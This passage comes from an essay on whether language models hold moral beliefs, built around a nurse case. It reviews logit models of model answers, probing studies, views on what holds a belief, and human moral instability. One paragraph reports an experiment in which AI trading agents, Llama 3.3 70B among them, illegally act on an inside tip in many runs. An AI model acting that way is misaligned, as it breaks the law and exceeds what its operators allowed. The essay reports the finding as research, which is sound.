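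Smolin and Wilder suppose that one hidden number, $z$, lies behind a model's 16 answers to a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill. If $P_j$ is the probability that the model answers "yes" to decision $j$, they link it to $z$ by

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Each side contains a logit, the logarithm of some odds, so this is a logit model. $\alpha_j$ measures how readily question $j$ draws a "yes", whatever the language model believes. $\beta_j$ measures how sharply the answers follow $z$, and it must be positive so that a higher $z$ always makes "yes" more likely. When the question asks for a probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that the stated figures scatter around $z$ itself, which fixes the scale of $z$.

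Without restrictions like these, the experiment would be uninformative. A single number with enough decimal places could encode any 16 answers, so some "belief" would always fit them.

In the nurse case, let "yes" stand for the verdict "wrong". If the first wording has an $\alpha$ of 0 and a $\beta$ of 1, the share of "wrong" answers equals $z$, so sampling faithfulness is a special case of the logit model. If $z$ is 0.7, 70 percent of answers to the first wording are "wrong". The same $z$ gives 45 percent for the paraphrase if its $\alpha$ is −1.05 and its $\beta$ is still 1.

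Matching one pair of percentages proves nothing, because some value of $\alpha$ will reconcile any two. The claim is testable because $\alpha$ depends only on the wording of the question, so it must be the same for every act. If $\alpha$ is −1.05, the model should call an act wrong 76 percent of the time under the paraphrase if it does so 90 percent of the time under the first wording, and an act at 30 percent should fall to 13 percent. If the paraphrase instead raises the share for some acts and lowers it for others, no single $\alpha$ will fit.

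### How well one number predicts the rest

Smolin and Wilder estimated the $\alpha$s and $\beta$s from about four-fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They did this for nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

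The main score for the predictions was concordance. Among pairs of patients where the model chose to screen one and not the other, concordance is the proportion in which the prediction ranks the screened patient higher. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Concordance was much lower for weaker models.

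Two further checks strengthen the result for strong language models. Smolin and Wilder gave each case a second hidden number, which would have improved the predictions if, for example, bets had depended on one opinion and screening decisions on another, but the predictions barely changed. They also fitted their model to two domains and two of the three ways of stating the terms, then predicted answers in the third domain with terms stated in the third way. These predictions stayed accurate for the strongest language models but got noticeably worse for the weaker ones, so predicting a weaker model's answers requires separate knowledge of each setting.

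In the best models, one stated probability has over 90 percent of the predictive power, measured as the margin above chance. If all of a model's other answers together predicted a decision with a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would reach at least 0.86. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute for the other answers.

The framing effects that fade in the strongest models are examples of the carpet effect. Weaker models often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold, though Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could make this reasonable. Even so, their answers to the different versions often rose and fell together across cases. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model can have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities.

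These scores are weaker evidence about close cases than they seem. A model that screens obviously ill patients and passes over obviously healthy ones will have a high concordance even if it is erratic about everyone in between, including the nurse. Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case in which one of the 16 answers was unreadable, which removed 37 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases and may have raised its score. They concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that $z$ is a belief. A pure interpretationist who accepted the results would have to count $z$ as a belief, at least about kidney disease.

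### From illness to wrongdoing

None of the three domains is moral, but the main test would still work on moral questions because the researchers infer $z$ entirely from the model's answers and don't need to know who was really ill.

The researchers needed to know the outcome to check that a model's decisions carried no information about it beyond the model's degree of belief. In strong models, this extra information averaged under 5 percent by Smolin and Wilder's measure. Nobody could run that check on whether the nurse did wrong, or settle a bet about it. A panel of ethicists might settle the bet, but then the model would be betting on what the panel will decide.

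It is also less clear what $z$ would measure. A patient either has the disease or does not, so it is natural to read a higher $z$ as more confidence. For the nurse, a higher $z$ could also mean a more serious wrong. A single hidden number could fit all the answers whether it measured confidence or seriousness.

The nearest thing to a moral version is Huang's experiment with 18 dilemmas. Huang first estimated a model's stance on each dilemma, $\theta$, from its numerical ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. The next step was to fit the model's forced choices under two opposite forms of a question with

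$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $m$ is the push that the form of the question gives and $s$ measures indecision. If $s$ is small, the model snaps from one verdict to the other as soon as $\theta$ crosses the balance point. Although every model ran at a temperature of 1, $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, so models with the same stance can produce very different splits.

Suppose $s$ is 0.3 for the model in the nurse case and a positive $\theta$ favours "wrong". The 70 and 45 percent figures for that case then imply a stance of about 0.10 and a push of about 0.16, so the wording affects the answers more than the stance does. For an act with a stance of 0.8, the same push would give 96 and 90 percent. Huang found that the two forms disagreed most where a model was near its balance point, but that is weak evidence for an underlying opinion, as with the divided Reddit disputes.

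Huang's comparison between different kinds of answer is stronger evidence. Models also stated in their own words what they would do, and a second model recorded each decision. Across the dilemmas, these decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings, which leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained, even though the two methods share neither a scale nor a set of options. Most of the disagreement among equivalent rating questions came from their form, and only about 10 percent came from resampling, so a researcher who wants to measure a model's stance should add new wordings before repeating the same ones.

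For three model settings, Huang replaced the whole question instead of only swapping "approve" for "oppose". GPT-5.6-Luna's strong tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed fell from 0.42 to 0.13. Stances on the old and new questions correlated at 0.75 to 0.82, so the opinion seems steadier than the bias. This gives some support to the view that there is an underlying opinion, but it is a problem for the method, which relies on each type of question having a stable $\alpha$ that researchers can learn and subtract.

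Older models did less well on a related test. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 of them five moral questions, including whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each model answered 161 times, each time picking from a different menu of 100 combinations of answers. A model with stable preferences should not choose one combination over another and later reverse that choice. Only seven models were more consistent than 95 percent of a large set of random choosers, and about two would have been expected to do so by chance. Limited menus may have made some models look worse than they were. But one of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, so passing did not require much capability.

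These experiments all collected opinions, and models' conduct may be less orderly. Researchers gave seven models 36 variations on a task in which an AI trading agent can rescue its company by acting illegally on an inside tip, and ran each one 300 times. Llama 3.3 70B broke the law in 43 percent of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88 percent when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen also varied widely, while the GPT and Claude models always refused. A company's name has no bearing on whether insider trading is wrong. Llama may have believed throughout that insider trading was wrong but acted on that belief only sometimes, so a moral version of the test needs to include conduct as well as verdicts.

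### Looking for the state inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that researchers can identify stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. They note that a model cannot collect winnings, so bets give it no reason to be honest, and that it does little except produce text, though this second point applies less to today's AI agents. However, researchers with access to a model's weights can read and change every number in it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation that marks a sentence as true or false. They propose four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

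| Condition | What it requires | In the nurse case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | There is no agreed answer to compare them with |
| Coherence | Rewordings get the same mark and negations the opposite one | "She acted wrongly" and "what she did was wrong" match, and "she did not act wrongly" is reversed |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the marks works for every subject | A method that works for cities also works for the nurse |
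| Use | The model relies on the mark when it writes | Altering the mark changes the verdict and the advice |

To test accuracy, researchers need claims whose truth is settled. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude "humans have free will" for this reason, and the claim about the nurse would fail too. Researchers could use moral claims that almost everybody accepts, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, but then a mark that meant "most people think so" would score as well as one that meant "true". Herrmann and Levinstein raise the same problem for factual claims, where researchers can partly solve it by including popular misconceptions. The moral equivalent would be a list of popular moral errors, and people who disagree about the nurse would probably disagree about the list.

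Herrmann and Levinstein do not require accuracy in every domain, so a researcher could get around this problem by finding the mark with facts about cities and then checking for it in the nurse case. This would work only if uniformity holds and the model treats moral claims as it treats geographical ones, which is in doubt.

Researchers usually look for an underlying state by training a probe on a model's internal activity, but several of these methods have failed to give coherent results. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had judged common facts with over 80 percent accuracy. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a similar drop when questions were paraphrased. Its probes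 looked for a direction of "honesty" in models that had learned to give wrong answers. They scored almost 1 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones, where 0.5 is chance, so they had evidently learned something about the phrasing.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a consistent direction for truth only in capable models. In those models, a probe trained on simple statements also works on logical variations of them and on short answers to questions. These results are preliminary and concern facts, and the experiments did not test whether the models use that direction when they answer.

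### Probes for moral representations

Paraphrase is the obvious test for a moral probe, but researchers have hardly begun to use it. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists it among the standard checks and leaves it to future work. The paper's probe scored 0.85 on kinds of sentence that were not in its training data. The sentences in each pair shared a morally loaded verb, so the probe was probably detecting more than words such as "betray". This does not yet show that it would give the same reading for both questions about the nurse.

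Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, probed three small models without chat training for six kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, and found distinct but related directions for them. Further probes distinguished neutral text from dilemmas, such as one about a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, with an average accuracy of 94 percent. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension, "not a pre-resolved judgment". This would fit the view that the model has no belief about such cases. However, the probes learned to separate moral text from neutral text, not right from wrong, so they could have missed a judgment.

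Finer moral detail is hard to recover. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tested whether probes could reconstruct how people sort situations into ten moral categories, and the best probe accounted for only 26 percent of the variation. A model could still judge the nurse without sorting her conduct as people do, and the information might be present in a form that such simple probes cannot read.

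The best evidence about use comes from Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They tested 14 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on pairs of phrases that differed by a word or two, with one morally better than the other, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. They looked for attention heads, the components that carry information forward from earlier words, whose output could shift the model's moral answer when copied from one phrase to the other.

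Removing the ten most important heads took away a fifth to a quarter of a model's preference for the better version. On 400 moral scenarios not written by the researchers, it took away 37 to 39 percent of the difference in how the model treated acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Removing ten heads at random took away 1 to 3 percent. The heads mattered whether or not the prompt contained the word "morally", and even when it contained no request for a judgment. So these models have internal components that shape their moral answers under several prompts, which partly meets the requirements of coherence and use.

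But the same heads played the same role when the phrases concerned rudeness, imprudence, ugly design or poor reasoning, so they are not specific to morality. Other internal features that had looked moral mostly responded to the word "morally". The mechanism Liga and colleagues found is closer to a general representation of better and worse than to one of true and false. If a model uses something like this when it judges the nurse, the hidden number behind its answers may represent how bad her lie seems rather than the model's confidence that it was wrong.

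Researchers need behavioural evidence as well as probes to settle whether one underlying state explains the varied answers. A researcher who finds a promising state inside a model still has to show that it does what a belief does, and *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that tools for looking inside models cannot show this on their own.

### A moral version of the test

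Researchers seem not to have run Smolin and Wilder's full test on moral questions, but it would be fairly easy to adapt.

1. Write 500 short cases, with the nurse's among them. Most should be close calls, because clear cases raise the concordance without showing much. None should be a famous dilemma whose usual answer the model could have memorised.
2. Ask 16 questions about each case, each in a new conversation. For the nurse, these would include both wordings, the probability that she acted wrongly, advice to a colleague in the same position, and a task in which the model files her case under good or bad practice. Some would set terms, such as "refer her to the complaints panel if the probability that she acted wrongly is at least 20 percent".
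3. Draw 20 samples for every question. This makes 160,000 answers, about an eighth of the number Huang collected.
4. Estimate each question's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 400 cases. For the other 100, including the nurse's, infer $z$ from everything except the verdicts, and then predict the share of "wrong" under each wording.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the protocol affected judgments of blame more than surface edits did, so most of the questions should share one answer format, and a few should vary it.

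Two of the 16 questions should guard against misreading $z$. One would ask how serious the wrong was, if she did wrong. If adding a second hidden number for seriousness improves the predictions, confidence and seriousness are separate in the model. The other would ask what share of the public would condemn her. If the model's verdicts follow this estimate when it differs from the stated probability, the model may be reporting other people's opinions.

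The researcher would also have to look at the nurse's case by itself. Suppose the other answers about her case imply a $z$ of 0.7, and the paraphrase lowers the share of "wrong" in the other cases by the amount that $\alpha$ = −1.05 implies. The predictions for her case are then 70 and 45 percent, and a single steady state explains both figures. If the paraphrase makes no difference in the other cases, the prediction is 70 percent for both wordings, and the 45 percent remains unexplained even if the concordance over all the cases is 0.95.

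The three views predict different results for her.

| What the researcher checks | Unsafe belief | Degree of confidence | No belief, or an in-between one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability that she did wrong | Near 1 in most conversations and near 0 in the rest | Close to 0.7 in nearly all of them | Changes with the kind of question |
| The same question, asked just after the verdict "wrong" | Near 1 | Still about 0.7 | Depends on how the user puts it |
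| Referral at a threshold of 20 percent, then at 90 percent | About 70 percent of the time at both | Nearly always at 20, rarely at 90 | No reliable difference in the right direction |
| Effect of the paraphrase | Could be any size | The size that other cases predict | A size that other cases do not predict |
| Predicting advice and filing from the other answers | Good within a conversation, but only averages across conversations | Good across conversations | Poor, unless each kind of answer has its own hidden number |

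The referral question separates the first two views most clearly. A model that is almost sure either way in each conversation should make the same decision at the 20 and 90 percent thresholds, whereas a model with a steady credence of 0.7 should refer her at only one of them. The second row is less reliable, because a model may report high confidence only because that fits the verdict already in the text.

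A real model could fit more than one column. In Smolin and Wilder's factual cases, answers that followed the same stretch of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different stretches, but answers from one stretch still helped predict answers from another. A model that showed the same pattern about the nurse would have a general leaning, which each conversation shifted one way or the other.

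## What would hold the belief: the model, the conversation or a character

If one doctor says the nurse acted wrongly and a colleague says she did not, they disagree, but neither has contradicted herself. Likewise, two verdicts from a language model are inconsistent only if the same believer gave both. So far we have assumed that the believer is the model. But the model answered in 200 separate conversations, and nothing in one could affect another, so each conversation may have had its own believer.

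Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what we are addressing when we use a chatbot. He leaves open whether it has real beliefs and speaks of "quasi-beliefs". In passages that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as a believer's. He admits that this standard is easy to meet, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat meets it. But we can still ask what holds a quasi-belief, just as we can for a belief.

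### The weights or the conversation

The obvious candidate for holding the belief is the model itself, meaning its design and weights. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, Chalmers rejects this candidate for three reasons. The model is an abstract object that can exist without running anywhere. It does not change during a conversation, whereas a believer would update its beliefs when the user supplied new facts. And the same weights behave so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits them.

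Treating the hardware as the believer instead would deal with the first reason. But a company may process one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and each machine handles many conversations at once. A single conversation would then involve several believers.

Chalmers therefore looks for the believer in the conversation. One possibility is the instance, which is the model together with the text of one conversation, regardless of which machines run it. He prefers what he calls a thread, because some chatbots switch between models partway through a conversation. A thread is a series of steps that each inherit the conversation's history from the step before, much as a person's memories carry over from one day to the next. Congdon describes Chalmers's comparison with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers can't remember their home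 lives at work or their work lives at home. If one of them condemned the nurse at the office and excused her at home, we might hesitate to call him inconsistent.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks even a conversation is too loosely connected to contain a lasting believer, because each step is processed separately and only the written record links it to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss his view in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

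Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the text carries over from one step to the next. For every token it reads or writes, a model stores numbers that it uses in later steps. When Llama 3 70B has processed 100 tokens, its next prediction draws on 64,000 of these stored links to earlier steps. Some of them carry something like a plan. When Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it internally represented "rabbit" before it began the line, which it then ended with that word. If a different model took over after the line's opening words, "His hunger", it would receive the words without the plan and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model brings a new mind, so they prefer the instance to the thread.

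The nurse experiment used one model throughout, so we count the same number of believers whether we identify them with instances or with threads. Either way, a believer lasts no longer than one conversation.

### A character that the model plays

The belief could also belong to the character the model plays. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an improvising actor. The model is given a description of a helpful assistant and continues the text with what such an assistant would be likely to say. They call the underlying system a simulator and say that it has no beliefs at all, although the character can appear to have them. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as the champions. On their account, it is playing a knowledgeable person in 2018, who would believe that.

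They add that the model does not settle on one character in advance. Many characters fit the text so far, and each reply rules some of them out. In the nurse example, characters who condemn her have 70 percent of the probability and characters who excuse her have 30 percent, but every one of them could be quite certain. The paraphrase might shift these probabilities because it fits a different mix of characters.

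Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models without chat training, and they say it is unclear how that training affects their picture. Beckmann and Butlin think newer research favours a more stable picture, in which chat training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. In one experiment they describe, researchers had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. In that activity, the roles differed mainly in how far each lay from the default assistant.

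Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a persona, which is a stable character with its own values, from a role that the persona performs. For example, an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests. The distinction helps to answer Congdon, who objects that prompting a model to play a villain reverses its quasi-beliefs at once, so these quasi-beliefs hardly amount to a psychological state. The reversal may be only a performance, like defending the nurse in a debating exercise.

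Changing a model's persona can change its internal signals. One signal that tracks how much a model favours a task responds strongly to creative writing when the model is the assistant, and strongly to writing a phishing email when it has an "evil" persona. Another signal, which tracks whether a claim is true, also depends on the persona. If moral verdicts work in the same way, there may be no fact about what the model thinks of the nurse that is independent of its persona.

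Keeling and Street locate the character in the exchange between user and model. They argue that it is real if predicting the conversation efficiently requires attributing beliefs and desires to it. Characters in a game of Dungeons and Dragons fail this test, because we can explain the game more simply in terms of the players' own minds. If they are right, asking a single question with a one-word answer seems a poor way to look for a character that holds beliefs, because it leaves so little exchange for one to emerge from.

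Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) also considers whole chat systems. It accepts that it at least makes sense to ask whether such a system has beliefs, but denies that simple ones do, because they cannot find out what is true by taking part in the world as we do, for example by going to see whether a pot is full of water. According to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), there is less need for caution about the word "belief" as systems gain vision, tools and bodies. These additions help more with factual questions than with moral ones. In the nurse's case, a camera on the ward could show whether the dying man was conscious, but not whether she was right to lie to him.

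### Counting believers in the nurse case

Beckmann and Butlin take two views of personas seriously. The believer could be a persona within a single conversation or the machinery that produces the same persona in every conversation. These views imply different numbers of believers in the first 100 conversations.

| Candidate | Believers | What the 70 to 30 split means |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | One believer wavers |
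| The instance or thread | 100 | Seventy believers disagree with thirty |
| A persona in one conversation | Probably 100 | Seventy believers disagree with thirty |
| A persona across conversations | Probably 1 | The assistant wavers |

The last two rows include "probably" because the persona might not be the same throughout. If the assistant gave all 70 "wrong" verdicts and a second persona gave the other 30, the last row would have two believers, both consistent. That is unlikely because, apart from special training, it usually takes a sustained or carefully constructed conversation to move a model away from the assistant, and this model was only asked a short question about a nurse. A researcher with access to the weights could check whether the model's internal activity was less assistant-like when it excused her.

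What holds the belief also affects which experiments are relevant. The tests of advice, inference and blame proposed earlier each use a new conversation. If the weights hold the belief, those tests examine the same believer in different ways. If each instance holds its own beliefs, every test examines a different believer, and the flip rates that researchers report are closer to opinion polls than to measurements of one mind.

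### Several answers from the same reasoning

Smolin and Wilder measured how much of a model's opinion belongs to the weights and how much to the instance. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each of their three domains: kidney disease, the game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For each case, each model wrote five passages of reasoning about how likely the disease, or its equivalent in the other domains, was, without being told to commit to a number. The researchers then asked for a probability five times from the end of each passage, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

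They compared the variation between passages with the variation among answers that followed the same passage:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between passages}}{\text{variance between passages} + \text{variance within passages}}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) would be 1 if the passage completely determined the answer and 0 if it had no effect. It was typically about 0.5, so about half of the variation in the probabilities stated for a case depended on which passage preceded it.

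The ICC does not measure how far the model's opinion moved. It could be 0.5 for a patient whose 25 estimates ran from 0.10 to 0.50, or for one whose estimates all lay between 0.28 and 0.32. The other half of the variation arose after the model had finished the passage. The prompt for a probability asked the model to reason again before answering, which gave it another chance to change its opinion.

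In a further test, the models wrote 20 passages per case and answered all 16 questions from the main experiment after each one. As before, Smolin and Wilder predicted the decisions from the stated likelihoods, and the likelihoods from the decisions. Predictions were usually better, sometimes much better, when the model had given both after the same passage. Answers given after a different passage about the same case still generally improved the predictions.

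Instances therefore seem to share a leaning, which each instance's reasoning then shifts. As in the main experiment, good overall scores do not show that this is true of close cases like the nurse's.

### A belief already held or formed on the spot

The model has the same weights and the same text in all 100 conversations before it writes its first token about the nurse, so its internal state is also the same, apart from rounding. That state cannot contain a settled verdict of "wrong" in 70 conversations and "not wrong" in the other 30. If the verdicts express opposite beliefs, those beliefs must have formed later, either during the reasoning or, if the model answers immediately, after the decoder sampled the verdict.

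Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers yes-or-no questions about it, and finally names it. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never chosen one. They note that an agent could avoid this by recording an object in a hidden note at the start. Models that reason before answering can write such a note in their reasoning. Once the reasoning about the nurse has reached a conclusion, regenerating only the final verdict will probably produce the same one each time.

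The branching experiment could therefore show when a verdict forms. Let $p_r$ be the probability of "wrong" after a passage $r$. These probabilities average 0.70, and the variance of a single verdict, counting "wrong" as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, is 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.21. The share of the variation that comes from the reasoning is then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_r)}{0.21}$$

Suppose that 70 passages out of 100 favour condemning the nurse. Three invented models with the same overall split could look like this.

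| Effect of the reasoning | "Wrong" after those 70 passages | "Wrong" after the other 30 | Share due to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the verdict | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Shifts it | 91% | 21% | 50% |
| Has no effect | 70% | 70% | 0% |

Smolin and Wilder's result most resembles the middle row, although it concerns stated probabilities about facts. In a moral experiment, the top row would mean that each instance formed its view while reasoning. The bottom row would fit a steady credence of 0.7, unchanged by the reasoning.

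A belief formed on the spot can still reveal older views. A woman who has never considered deathbed lies may answer at once because she has firm views about honesty. In the top row of the table, however, the weights can produce a case for either verdict, and chance determines which one the model writes. The weights may lean toward one verdict, but they contain no settled verdict for the reasoning to uncover. On many easier questions they probably do contain one, since switching reasoning on seldom changed the verdict in Madur's experiment.

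### Does counting instances define inconsistency away?

Anything looks consistent if we divide it finely enough. If we counted a man as a new believer each morning, he could condemn the nurse on Monday and excuse her on Tuesday without contradicting himself. Congdon goes further with chatbots, suggesting that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens. On that view, a believer would last for only one token and could hardly contradict anything.

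Chalmers's approach is open to this suspicion because one of his criteria for identifying what we talk to is that its apparent beliefs and desires cohere. If we reject the weights as the holder of the belief because the verdicts they produce conflict, we cannot then count the consistency of instances as a finding.

Beckmann and Butlin consider a similar problem for the view that one persona spans many conversations. Two users might give the persona conflicting news, so that it believes a claim in one conversation and denies it in another. They think this is no stranger than a person having different beliefs at different times, since different experiences explain the difference in both cases. That defence does not fit the nurse example well, because all 100 conversations began with the same text and any later differences in "experience" came only from the random sampling of tokens.

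Someone who attributes beliefs to instances can defend the boundary between conversations without appealing to consistency. Earlier computations feed into later ones within a conversation, but not across separate conversations. We blame a person for contradicting herself partly because she could have noticed, but an instance can't notice that it contradicts another instance because it has no access to what the other wrote. This could change if agents had longer lives and persistent memory, a possibility described in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024). If a chatbot read its earlier verdicts on the nurse before answering, a reversal would be much harder to treat as a different believer's opinion.

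A single instance can also contradict itself. To test for this, a researcher could ask both wordings well apart in one conversation and see whether the verdict changed with no new information. A consistent verdict would be weak evidence of belief, because the first answer would still be in the text and the model could simply repeat it. But a changed verdict would be an inconsistency whether we attribute the belief to the model, the conversation or a character.

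The best reply is that separate counting removes the contradiction but not the instability. Just before it answers, a single instance has a 0.30 chance of excusing the nurse, and would have had a 0.55 chance if the researcher had used the other wording. Both chances are facts about that instance, and the other conversations are only evidence for them. If the instance then condemns her and is right, its belief is still unsafe. If it has a credence, the two wordings still give different figures for it. On the dispositional account, its tendencies before it answers fit neither verdict well.

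An instance may fit the description of a believer much better after it answers. Once it has reasoned its way to "wrong", it might respond as a believer would to the tests of advice, blame and firmness until the conversation ends, which may be stable enough for Schwitzgebel's conditions. If a user wants to know what the chatbot will say next, that could be enough to say it believes the nurse did wrong. But a hospital whose staff will each start a new conversation would need to know what answers the model's weights tend to produce.

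## Whether people who waver on moral questions lack beliefs

People also give opposite answers to the same moral question. A woman may tell one colleague in March that a kind lie to a dying patient is wrong, and tell another in April that it is fine, without having learned anything relevant in between. We don't usually conclude that she has no moral beliefs. The parity argument asks us to treat language models the same way:

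1. People give opposite verdicts on the same case when only the day, the order of the questions or the wording has changed.
2. We still credit these people with moral beliefs.
3. So it is possible to give opposite verdicts and have moral beliefs.
4. So opposite verdicts alone cannot show that a model has none.

This removes one reason for denying that models have moral beliefs, but it isn't evidence that they have them, since tossing a coin also produces opposite answers. For people, we have plenty of other evidence of moral beliefs, such as what they do, what they regret and what they refuse to do for money.

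The argument also depends on what "moral beliefs" means. Saying that the woman has some moral beliefs, for example that cruelty is wrong, is a different claim from saying that she has a belief about this particular lie, and the human evidence supports one more strongly than the other.

### Asking people again

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, tested 122 adults in two sessions at least eight days apart. Participants answered "yes" or "no" to whether it was appropriate to sacrifice something valuable, usually a life, in each of five dilemmas. Each person's average answer in one session correlated at 0.66 with their average in the other, which the researchers interpreted as high consistency. But a person who changed one answer from "yes" to "no" and another from "no" to "yes" would have the same average both times.

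Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, counted changes in individual verdicts. They asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and asked again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). About half the ratings changed, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, shifting by an average of 3.6 points. These reversals were spread across many participants, with 46 percent reversing no verdicts, 33 percent reversing one, and only about 5 percent reversing three or more. These dilemmas may not be unusual, since *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) found that answers to general moral questionnaires were about as stable.

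Some of these people may have changed their minds for good reasons, which would not be wavering. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by asking a third time, a week later. If each person's verdicts are independent random draws, like a model's samples, half of the people who have just reversed should reverse again. This holds however strongly each person favors one verdict, because a reversal is equally likely to be toward the favored verdict or away from it. If the changes were lasting changes of mind, few should reverse again.

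People who had reversed a verdict once had about five times the odds of reversing again as people who had not. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes did not generally persist. However, only 12 percent of all verdicts reversed that week, so their figures imply, very roughly, that a third of the people who had reversed once reversed again. That is fewer than random draws would produce but more than we would expect from settled changes of mind. Participants who reported changing their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for only 19 percent of the reversals.

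Two other studies repeated the same questions many more times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, 52 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people made their own usual choice about 99 percent of the time. On the three disputed pairs, they did so 86 to 88 percent of the time, with individuals ranging from 50 to 100 percent. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer.

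These reversals were probably not accidental, because the program asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Haste did not explain them either. On one disputed pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over their unusual answers and 9.1 seconds over their usual ones. The best predictor of a reversal was how close the choice was. The researchers used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as years of life gained, and people wavered most when the two patients scored nearly equal on those weights.

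Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, 6 to 20 percent of answers differed from the person's usual one, depending on the pair, and people again changed their answers more often on harder pairs.

### Changing the order and the wording

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The dilemmas included versions of the trolley problem. In one version, you can flip a switch to divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a man into the boxcar's path.

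The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when they saw the switch case first, but only 46 percent did when they saw the pushing case first.

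Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) ran a larger follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. They also tested whether wording affected participants' answers. Participants read about a disaster and chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people at risk and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. One version said how many people would be saved, and the other said how many would die.

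| Judgment | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers who chose the gamble | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Other academics who chose the gamble | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |
| All participants who rated pushing and switching as equally bad or good | 24% (switch first) | 45% (push first) |

Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects. The effects were also not detectably smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, although these groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest difference. The earlier effect of order on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not reappear, with 59 percent of philosophers endorsing it after one order and 62 percent after the other. Philosophers' general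 principles may therefore be steadier than the first study suggested, and steadier than their verdicts on cases.

According to Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, the effects of how a question is put have held up, while those of subtle cues in the surroundings have not. People are also sensitive to what this reference has called protocol. *Moral preference reversals* reports six experiments with 719 people, in which participants rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few when they judged the acts separately, but reversed that order when they judged them side by side.

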